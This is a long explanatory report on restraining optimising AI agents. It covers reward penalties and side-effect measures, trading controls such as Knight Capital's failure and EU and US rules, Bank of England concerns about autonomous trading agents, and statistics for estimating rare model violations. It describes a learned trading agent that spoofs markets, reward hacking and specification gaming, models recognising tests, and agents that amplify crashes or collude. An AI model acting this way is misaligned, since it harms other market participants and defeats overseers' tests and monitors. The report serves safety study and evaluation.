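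Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. In two reward models for language, they found that the rewards looked light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent. The theorem about heavy tails shows only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them.

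Trading is more worrying because profits are known to be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the reward, the obvious fix, removes an agent's incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the cap. With a cap of $1,000 in each direction, losing $1 million would count the same as losing $1,000. Byrd's unconstrained agent had rare catastrophic losses, and such a cap would have kept their full size out of its reward.

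### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* also penalises drift from a reference policy, but measures it with the *chi-squared divergence*. This is the average of the ratio π/π₀, minus 1, rather than the average of the ratio's logarithm. In the table above, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 for both glitches, so the penalty for the larger one is no longer negligible.

The method compares how often each policy reaches each situation, as well as which actions it takes there. This matters because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

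The guarantee depends on the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. If gains are measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the agent doubles its proxy gain but the divergence rises to 16, the lower bound falls to −0.5, and the policy may be worse than the reference. A designer who can estimate r can therefore tell when the bound no longer guarantees an improvement, without seeing the true reward.

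The table shows the true reward in three simulations, with values closer to zero being better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with the chi-squared penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
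| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Each penalty prevented the collapse caused by optimising the proxy alone, but only the chi-squared penalty clearly improved on the reference policy in all three. These results use the best strength for each penalty, which would be hard to find for a designer who couldn't measure the true reward. A trading firm would also need a reference policy that doesn't manipulate, as with a quantilizer.

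### Penalties for side effects

A designer who has no trusted behaviour for the agent to copy can penalise it for changing the world more than it needs to. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits such a penalty into a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it.

*Relative reachability* measures the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. Suppose a room has 100 possible arrangements, half of which include an intact vase. An agent that did nothing could still reach all 100. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only 50, so the penalty is 0.5 times a weight chosen by the designer. Moving a chair adds little or no penalty because the agent can move it back.

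*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. As Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) define it in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

where each Qᵢ estimates how well the agent could pursue some other goal i after taking action a or doing nothing. The goals can be arbitrary. Breaking a machine interferes with many of them, so the penalty can discourage it even if no goal mentions the machine.

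The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

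Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that doing nothing is not always safe, for instance while driving on a motorway. This baseline also removes good reasons for an agent to undo what it has done. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping is penalised immediately for the vase that the wind would knock over if the door stayed open, so it gains nothing by closing the door behind it.

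### What happened in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours and a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building or removing patterns. It gains or loses no points for wrecking fragile green patterns nearby, but the test measures that damage with a separate score that the agent never sees.

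Wainwright and Eckersley penalised an agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. In one building task, an agent without the penalty completed 48 percent of the work, with a damage score of 0.35. A penalty of 1 reduced completion to 42 percent and damage to 0.21, and a penalty of 2 reduced them to 27 percent and 0.13. The results were much worse on boards where new cells kept appearing at random. There, a penalty of 1.5 cut completion of the building task from 48 to 3 percent. In a removal task, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disruption of harmless random growth from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new cells to keep the board as it had started.

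Turner and colleagues did better with AUP, using a single randomly generated goal. The table compares their agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building, fewer fragile patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Building, more fragile patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with random growth | 111% | 39% |
| Removing patterns | About equal | About 75% |

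The penalty reduced damage in every task and usually cost nothing in reward. With a much stronger penalty, though, the agent stopped moving altogether.

Results from SafeLife also show that optimising poorly does not make an agent safe. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh tested agents on 13,000 levels in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*. An agent that acted at random had a damage score of 0.69, while the trained agents scored between 0.23 and 0.32. The least damaging agent passed only 4 percent of levels, but another that passed 71 percent did almost as little damage. Among the more capable agents, the worst damage came in episodes with middling rewards, perhaps because the agent had only partly learned what to do.

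### Why contests strain these penalties

SafeLife has no opponents, whereas in a contest an agent often wins by reducing what a rival can do. Capturing a chess opponent's queen makes nearly every position with that queen unreachable, so relative reachability would penalise good play. AUP would similarly penalise an agent for earning an honest profit, because money changes its ability to pursue almost any other goal. If a designer changed AUP to penalise only losses of ability, the agent could usually sabotage rivals without penalty, because sabotage seldom reduces the saboteur's own abilities.

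Spoofing can look almost harmless by these measures because the agent cancels its false bids, the order book returns to normal and the price falls back. The main lasting change is that money has moved from other traders to the agent, which also happens when it trades honestly. A stronger penalty would therefore suppress honest trading along with spoofing.

*Be Considerate* (2021) proposes that an agent weigh the welfare and future options of others instead of only its own abilities, and its method can weight groups differently. A designer could count harm to customers fully and ignore harm to rivals, which would discourage the agent from withholding refunds but permit it to attack rivals. If the designer counted harm to rivals too, the agent would be penalised as much for beating them fairly as for cheating them out of the same sum.

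The baseline is also harder to define. Chess players cannot pass, so "doing nothing" is not a legal move. A trader can do nothing, but the result depends on what everyone else would have done without its order, which nobody can observe. Even a small order may change many later ones. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such sensitive environments, a strong penalty stops the agent from acting, while a weak one fails to prevent real harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that existing work had studied a single agent's effects, and suggests extending it to agents that cooperate.

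### Does a restrained agent lose?

Many developers will object that a restrained agent loses to an unrestrained one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the related point that limiting how hard an agent optimises restricts everything it plans and does. It predicts that the method will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

The profit lost by limiting optimisation depends partly on how much better the best honest strategy is than very good ones. Suppose the expected daily profits of 10,000 honest strategies follow a bell curve with an average of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $500. The best would earn about $2,900, a 1 percent quantilizer about $2,300 and a 10 percent quantilizer about $1,900. A firm could accept that difference in a market where the second-best trader also makes money, but not in a tournament with a single prize. The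 gap would be wider if profits were heavy-tailed.

Restraint can improve performance. Wainwright and Eckersley had found a trade-off between safety and reward, but Turner and colleagues' penalised agent earned more reward than the unpenalised one in two of the four tasks. Turner and colleagues suggest that this is possible because learned policies are imperfect, and the penalty may have helped the agent learn. An agent already close to the best possible policy would have less to gain. Byrd's corrected trading agents, by contrast, earned about two-thirds less profit than the unconstrained agent.

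A designer can also restrain only the part of the optimisation that causes trouble. DeepMind's paper suggests rewarding an agent in training only for results within a limited time, and using an overseer's approval to judge whether each step is sensible. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this approach prevented language-model agents from learning multi-step reward hacks. A false bid makes money only through a later sale, so an agent trained this way would not be rewarded for placing one unless the overseer approved. The time limit would have to be shorter than the scheme, which may last less than a second, and the overseer would have to recognise which bids were false.

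Limiting its own agent doesn't help a firm whose rival wins by cheating. If spoofing brings the rival $60,000 a day, no honest strategy will close the gap. Only a rule that binds both firms can remove the rival's advantage.

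## How do financial markets limit trading algorithms?

Financial markets limit trading algorithms mainly through external controls that apply whatever a program's objective is. Brokers check orders on their way to an exchange, exchanges pause trading after large price moves, and regulators fine firms for abuse. These controls can stop a faulty program that trades far too much. They are much weaker against a program that profits by misleading other traders or deepening a crisis, because it can do so with orders of ordinary size and price.

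### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

The main American rule is Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market. The SEC adopted it in 2010 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. A broker's systems must reject orders outside set limits on price or size, orders that look like accidental duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit. Brokers set these limits themselves, but they must keep direct control of the checks, so a customer with a profitable algorithm cannot loosen them.

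The EU's counterpart, RTS 6, has applied since 2018 to firms that trade by algorithm. It requires similar limits on the price, value and size of orders, and a cap on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that turns off a strategy after a set number of trades and keeps it off until a staff member turns it back on.

A check on single orders will catch a trader who types 100,000 instead of 1,000, but not a program that sends an order for 1,000 a hundred times. Position limits can stop such a program because they cap the total that a trader or firm may hold. They also make it harder to corner a market. Position limits and message caps do little against spoofing, which can work with a small position and few messages.

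### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a large American broker. Its software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes how that software failed on 1 August 2012:

1. The software still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg needed a running count of filled shares to know when to stop. Knight moved the counting code in 2005 and never retested the old function.
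2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
3. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
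4. The market opened at 9:30. The eighth server read the flag in the old way and kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests.
5. Staff could not find the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million and needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days. The SEC later fined it $12 million.

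The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would not have stopped them. Price limits might have blocked some, but only after Knight's own trading had moved the price a long way. A limit on the firm's total position would have worked. Knight had set one of $2 million on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would probably have stopped the program within seconds. Since 2011, Rule 15c3-5 had required brokers to have an automatic limit of this kind.

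External limits suit Knight's case unusually well because the program was losing money, its positions grew enormously, and a computer could total those positions exactly. Byrd's spoofing agent, by contrast, was making money with a few hundred shares at a time, and no total in its account would have looked alarming.

### Stopping one program or the whole market

A kill switch would also have limited Knight's losses. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange at once. This works whatever the fault is, but somebody has to decide to use it, and it can't undo trades. Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes looking for the problem. RTS 6 also requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds, though Knight was adding about $12 million of unwanted positions every five seconds. If many firms switched off their programs together, the market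 could lose the buyers needed to stop a fall.

Circuit breakers pause trading for everyone. In the US, the stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent, and again if it falls 13 percent. A 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. Even a short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. Many individual shares had no comparable pause, and some briefly traded for a penny. Regulators later added price bands for individual shares.

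A circuit breaker halts trading when a price moves past a set threshold, whatever the reason for the move. It interrupts a justified fall as well as a panic, and misses manipulation that moves a price by only a few cents. A learning agent that profits from falling prices might also learn that it earns most by selling just before the price reaches the threshold.

### Testing, surveillance and fines

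Under RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, then limit what and how much it may trade when first introducing it. Once a year, the firm must run its systems with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. This test can show whether the software will cope with a busy day, but it reveals little about what a learned policy would do if a large fund collapsed.

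The testing rules are also designed for software that comes in versions, since a firm has to test again before a substantial update. An agent that keeps learning from its trades changes a little each day. Perhaps no single change would count as substantial, but after a year the agent could behave quite differently from the one that passed the tests.

RTS 6 requires firms to automatically monitor their own trading for signs of manipulation, and regulators can impose heavy fines when they find it. In 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over at least eight years of spoofing by its traders in metals and US government bond futures. A fine that comes so late may change how managers behave, but it doesn't affect a learned policy unless the firm builds the expected cost into the agent's reward.

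### A trader that profits from instability

In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall described a danger that none of these controls directly addresses. Hall is an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that looks for threats to the financial system. He imagined two neural networks that choose and carry out their own trades. "Val" trades on what an asset is worth, while "Flo" predicts what other traders will do next.

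Val is vulnerable to sudden changes in the market. A tiny change to a photograph of a panda once made an image classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence. Hall asks whether a tiny change in prices could similarly turn a signal to buy into a signal to sell heavily. People would struggle to tell whether the network had made an error or found something real in the prices.

Flo can profit from such upheavals, and so has an incentive to make them larger or more frequent. Suppose a fund in trouble has to sell, and its sales alone would lower the share price from $100 to $95. An agent that sells 1,000 borrowed shares at $98 and buys them back at $95 gains $3,000. If it sells 10,000 at an average of $97, its own sales might set off other investors' automatic sell orders and push the price to $90. It gains $50,000 if it buys the shares back at an average of $92. An agent rewarded for profit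 would learn to make the larger sale. A ban on false orders would not apply, because all the agent's orders are genuine. The agent also ends with no position, so a position limit would help only if it was tight enough to restrict the sale itself.

Hall adds that this tendency might appear only when a shock hits. This could happen without the agent being deceptive. When no fund is being forced to sell, the agent has nothing to amplify, so its managers see only its ordinary trading.

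Hall called the argument a thought experiment and said it did not describe markets at the time. Simulations support parts of it. Hall cites an early version of Dou and colleagues' work on collusion, and in their later market with trend-followers, speculating programs learned to feed bubbles. The programs in the collusion study also learned price-trigger strategies that a run of calm days would not reveal, although these punished rivals rather than deepening a crash. An agent could learn to amplify shocks only if it experienced some during training, in a market that reacted to its orders.

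### Rule books, sandboxes and stress tests

Hall proposes keeping the outside controls on trading agents, including tightly monitored loss limits and a kill switch, and adding controls on what the agents learn. Firms would train agents on the regulators' rule book, an approach modelled on Anthropic's 2022 work on training a language model to follow a written "constitution". Firms would have to fit the rules to their own systems, update the training whenever an agent's behaviour departed from what regulators meant, and repeat the training so that the agent did not forget. They would also have to test whether the agent valued compliance itself "rather than just not getting caught".

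The method suits language models better than a network like Flo, which reads prices and produces orders. Someone would have to turn the rule book into a reward for such a network, and the rule against spoofing depends on intent. Even language models sometimes break rules they can state correctly.

A firm could test its agent in a multi-agent sandbox, a simulated market where several agents trade and learn together. It could then see how its agent and the others affect each other, which it can't learn from recorded prices. The sandbox would also need forced sellers and other shocks, or an agent like Flo would look harmless there too.

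Hall's stress tests would differ from the usual kind in three ways. Testers would search for the conditions that produce the worst behaviour, because a neural network may respond smoothly to a range of scenarios but abruptly to one between them. They would study what the agent does under stress as well as whether the firm survives. They would also repeat the tests, since an agent can forget its training or change in response to other agents.

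*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that any of these measures would be enough. Brunnermeier argues that people may be unable to understand an AI agent's decision rule using human concepts. Outsiders could then neither fully specify nor verify the agent's objectives, and misalignment would become undetectable. "Undetectable" seems too strong, because someone with the order records could catch Byrd's agent spoofing without understanding how it made its choices. But the argument is a reason to prefer limits that work without such understanding, like the one that Knight failed to connect. Brunnermeier proposes dividing markets so that a human fallback remains.

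Hall also mentions a more modest option, which some firms were already using in 2024. They use a neural network to look for trading signals and a simpler, more predictable program to make the trades. This gives up some of the network's advantage, and the simpler program can still act on a signal that works only because it exploits others.

### The official position in late 2026

Officials have become more concerned, though they still think few such agents are trading. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026 the Bank rejected the committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations focused on herding,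 in which many agents make the same trade at once.

In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents could amplify a crisis if they responded alike to the same trigger. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

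Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch for faulty AI models, and of including public goals in agents' objectives. Including a goal such as market stability would require a way to measure it, and a poor measure could miss instability. In Aldridge's model, for instance, a market with long runs of falling prices can have the same volatility as one with short runs.

Breeden also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, interprets this as a possible change of approach after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden said only that more sophisticated governance might be needed. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead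 of regulation, as Popowicz (2026) reports in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*.

Hall returned to the subject in November, saying that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A loss of liquidity would make the other two problems worse, because a given sale moves the price further when fewer traders are willing to buy.

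Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee still considered the use of such agents in systemically important functions limited, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. It also warned that agents could put pressure on markets even if each one worked as intended.

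Business Quarter reports figures from an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in British markets. Of the financial firms that completed the full survey, 80 percent used agents to support human decisions, and 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions. At the next level up, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial firms in general, so the share that let an agent choose its own trades could be smaller still.

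Many traders doubt that such agents are close. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in believing this, but the survey gives their view some support. Relationships probably protect traders who negotiate large deals with one another more than those who send anonymous orders to an exchange. Hall remembers racing other traders to react to American employment figures, and says no sensible person now expects to make money that way.

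## How many tests does it take to measure a rare violation?

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a violation that occurs once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 tests. In general, the number of tests is about three divided by the violation rate. Other methods can need far fewer tests, but they depend on knowing something about where violations occur or assuming that unseen cases resemble observed ones.

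### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a fraction p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one violation in n tests is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 in 10,000, as with the trading agent's ruinous fines, a thousand tests have only a 9.5 percent chance of revealing a violation. If the firm then uses the agent for 100,000 runs, it should expect about ten violations.

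After n clean tests, a tester can also calculate how high the violation rate p could be. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. This value is called a 95 percent upper limit because, if the true rate were higher, n tests would all be clean less than 5 percent of the time.

| Tests | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 violation | Upper limit on the rate if all are clean |
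|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.003% |

After a thousand clean tests, the limit is still 30 times the true rate in this example. A firm that plans 100,000 runs and wants to rule out an average of more than one violation across them needs 300,000 clean tests, three times the number of planned runs. Plain testing to this standard always takes more runs than the planned use itself.

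The limit also assumes that one agent is tested once. Suppose a firm tests 20 versions of an agent, each with a true violation rate of 3/n, and releases any version that shows no violations. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than ruling out a high one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10 percent takes 10 million tests. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so a 10 percent error requires about 100 failures.

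### When tests do not resemble use

All of these formulas assume that tests present the same situations as real use, in the same proportions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why ordinary safety tests don't meet this assumption: they cover too few kinds of use, their designers choose prompts for their difficulty, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

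Failures often cluster, so tests that miss a cluster can badly underestimate the failure rate. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. In one problem, 82 percent of an OpenAI model's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. A tester who left out 2/7 would have measured about a fifth of the true failure rate, no matter how many other versions they tried.

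Small changes in wording can matter as much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft's Phi-4 about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. They then had another model reword the question 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4. The highest estimate for any rewording was 19 percent.

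Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make their tests resemble real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming the rates would be the same as the previous model's.

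The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of specification gaming that had appeared in an earlier model. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently, and not from changes in what users asked. This is a bad sign for trading firms, because a simulated market has to reproduce other traders as well as tools.

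A trading test also has fewer independent cases than it seems to. Ten thousand orders from one simulated day share the same news and competitors, so they may reveal little more about how the agent behaves on other days than a single test would.

### Why rarity undermines detectors

Counting violations also requires a detector, and one that works well on a balanced test can raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Byrd's spoofing detector raised 36 false alarms on about 505,400 acceptable stretches of trading, or about 7 per 100,000, and 99.8 percent of its alarms were correct.

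In that test, though, 3.2 percent of the stretches were spoofing. Suppose instead that the figure is 1 in 100,000, and that the recogniser checks 10 million stretches:

- 100 stretches are spoofing, and it catches practically all of them.
- 9,999,900 are acceptable, and it raises 9,999,900 × 36/505,400 ≈ 712 false alarms.
- The share of alarms that are right is 100/(100 + 712), or about 12 percent.

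The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = pd/(pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the violation rate, d is the share of violations the detector catches and f is its false-alarm rate. When violations are about as common as false alarms, roughly half the alarms are right. The recogniser is equally accurate on each kind of stretch in both cases. Only the mix has changed.

An investigator might be happy to check eight alarms to find one case of spoofing, but the recogniser would be nearly useless for measuring how often spoofing occurs. It would raise 812 alarms for 100 real cases. A tester could subtract the expected 712 false alarms, but that number depends on a false-alarm rate estimated from only 36 examples. It is therefore uncertain by about 17 percent, or about 120 alarms, which is more than the number of real cases.

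The problem also affects language models that judge other models' answers. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models that had been trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, a judge model marked 1.6 percent of the answers as harmful. When Llama gave 10,000 random answers to each request, the judge marked at least one answer as harmful for 74 percent of the requests. A single answer reveals little, but part of the increase could be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests even if the model never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make errors.

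At a forecast rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000, if a grader wrongly flagged one reply in 100,000, those errors would make up more than half the count.

### Testing where violations are likely

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of tests by concentrating them on situations where violations are likely, then correcting for the unrepresentative mix. Let u(x) be the probability of situation x in use and t(x) its probability in the tests. After n tests,

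estimated rate = (1/n) × sum of v(xᵢ) × u(xᵢ)/t(xᵢ),

where v(xᵢ) is 1 if test i produced a violation and 0 if it didn't. The ratio u/t is the test's *weight*. A situation that is 500 times as common in the tests as in use gets a weight of 1/500.

Suppose a trading agent breaks a rule only on days with a sudden price shock. Shocks occur on 1 day in 1,000, and the agent breaks the rule on a tenth of those days, so the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester makes half of 1,000 test days shock days, so each shock day gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 of these 500 days produce violations, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 1 in 10,000, with a typical error of about 14 percent. Plain testing would need more than 500,000 days to be as accurate.

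Now suppose the agent also breaks the rule on 1 in 50 of the quiet days before public holidays, and that these make up 1 day in 50. This adds 4 violations per 10,000 days, so the true rate is 5 in 10,000. If the tests include no such days, the estimate stays at 1 in 10,000 no matter how long the tester continues. Importance sampling gives the right rate on average only if every situation in which a violation can occur in use has some chance of appearing in the tests.

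A tiny chance of testing a pre-holiday day is hardly better. If 1 test day in 10,000 is a pre-holiday day, its weight is 0.02/0.0001 = 200. A tester who runs 1,000 tests will see no pre-holiday violation about 499 times in 500, and will then report a rate near 1 in 10,000. In the remaining case, one violation adds 200/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 20 percent. The estimates average to the true rate, but almost all are too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

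Kim and colleagues guard against extreme weights by drawing some tests from the original mix of situations. If a tenth of the tests come from that mix, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents wild estimates, but the tester may still miss a kind of violation nobody thought of, because only 100 of the 1,000 tests are drawn from the original mix.

The reduction in testing is largest when failures are concentrated. Kim and colleagues' method learned which versions of a mathematics problem caused failures, and in the best case it needed 156 times fewer model runs than plain testing. In another case it needed about 4 times fewer runs, and this rose to 16 times fewer when the model answered by majority vote among 16 attempts instead of 4. The larger vote removed random errors and left the failures caused by particular numbers in the problem.

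### From single words to whole answers

Importance sampling is an old statistical method. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) defined the problem for language models as *low-probability estimation*. The task is to estimate the chance that a model produces a certain kind of output on inputs from a precisely specified source, when such outputs are too rare to find by random sampling.

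They used three very small models and asked how often each would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight sources. They then picked tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs.

One group of methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the token more likely. The other, *activation extrapolation*, did not need to find such an input. Its main version recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat random sampling.

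Wu and Hilton still had hopes for the second approach because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can practically reverse. No search will find an input that produces a given code, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero, even though it is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

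Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that such zeros were common for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the known true rates, which a developer with a real model would not have, and this adjustment hid the zeros. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu introduced a third method that was less biased. The best method depended on how bad each kind of error is. If underestimating is much worse, as it would be for a catastrophic violation, the method that overestimates can be the better choice.

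Later work moved from single tokens to whole answers, where the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, then sampled answers from it and weighted them by how likely the original model was to give them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain testing. Yang and colleagues changed the model's parameters instead and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For their most easily checked events below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain testing, even counting the training of the altered model. Its estimates were still imprecise, with 95 percent of those on GPT-2 typically falling within a factor of 16 of the true value. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation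 in Language Models*, sample from the original model without building a second one, and shift effort towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event.

These methods need access to the model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and answers, because they split a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. To estimate the chance of an extremely long answer, for example, a tester could draw 100 prompts, keep the ten with the longest answers, and vary those to get 100 prompts whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest of the ten. The tester then repeats the process. If a tenth of the answers pass the final threshold at the fourth stage, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues applied this method to models including GPT-5.4 and Claude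 Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts came from an artificial source, so they describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as rates in real use.

Splitting works for length because an answer can be part of the way to being too long. Yang and colleagues point out that many harms, such as a combination of commands that deletes important data, have no intermediate progress to measure. A tester could use a recogniser's score to guide a search for spoofing, but would then be estimating how often the agent gets a high score, not how often it misleads other traders.

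### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate risks in situations they have not tested. Each prompt has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A larger set of prompts will usually contain a worse worst prompt, and Jones and colleagues found that the worst probability tends to grow in a regular way. They convert each probability P to a score,

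−log(−log P),

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. If the points lie close to a straight line, they extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the worst has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth worst has 10⁻⁶. The tenth worst is the worst one would expect in a set of 100. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 shrinks the magnitude of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. A straight line means every further tenfold increase shrinks it by a third again, to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about 1.7 percent of the time, although no prompt in the test did so more than once in 10,000 attempts.

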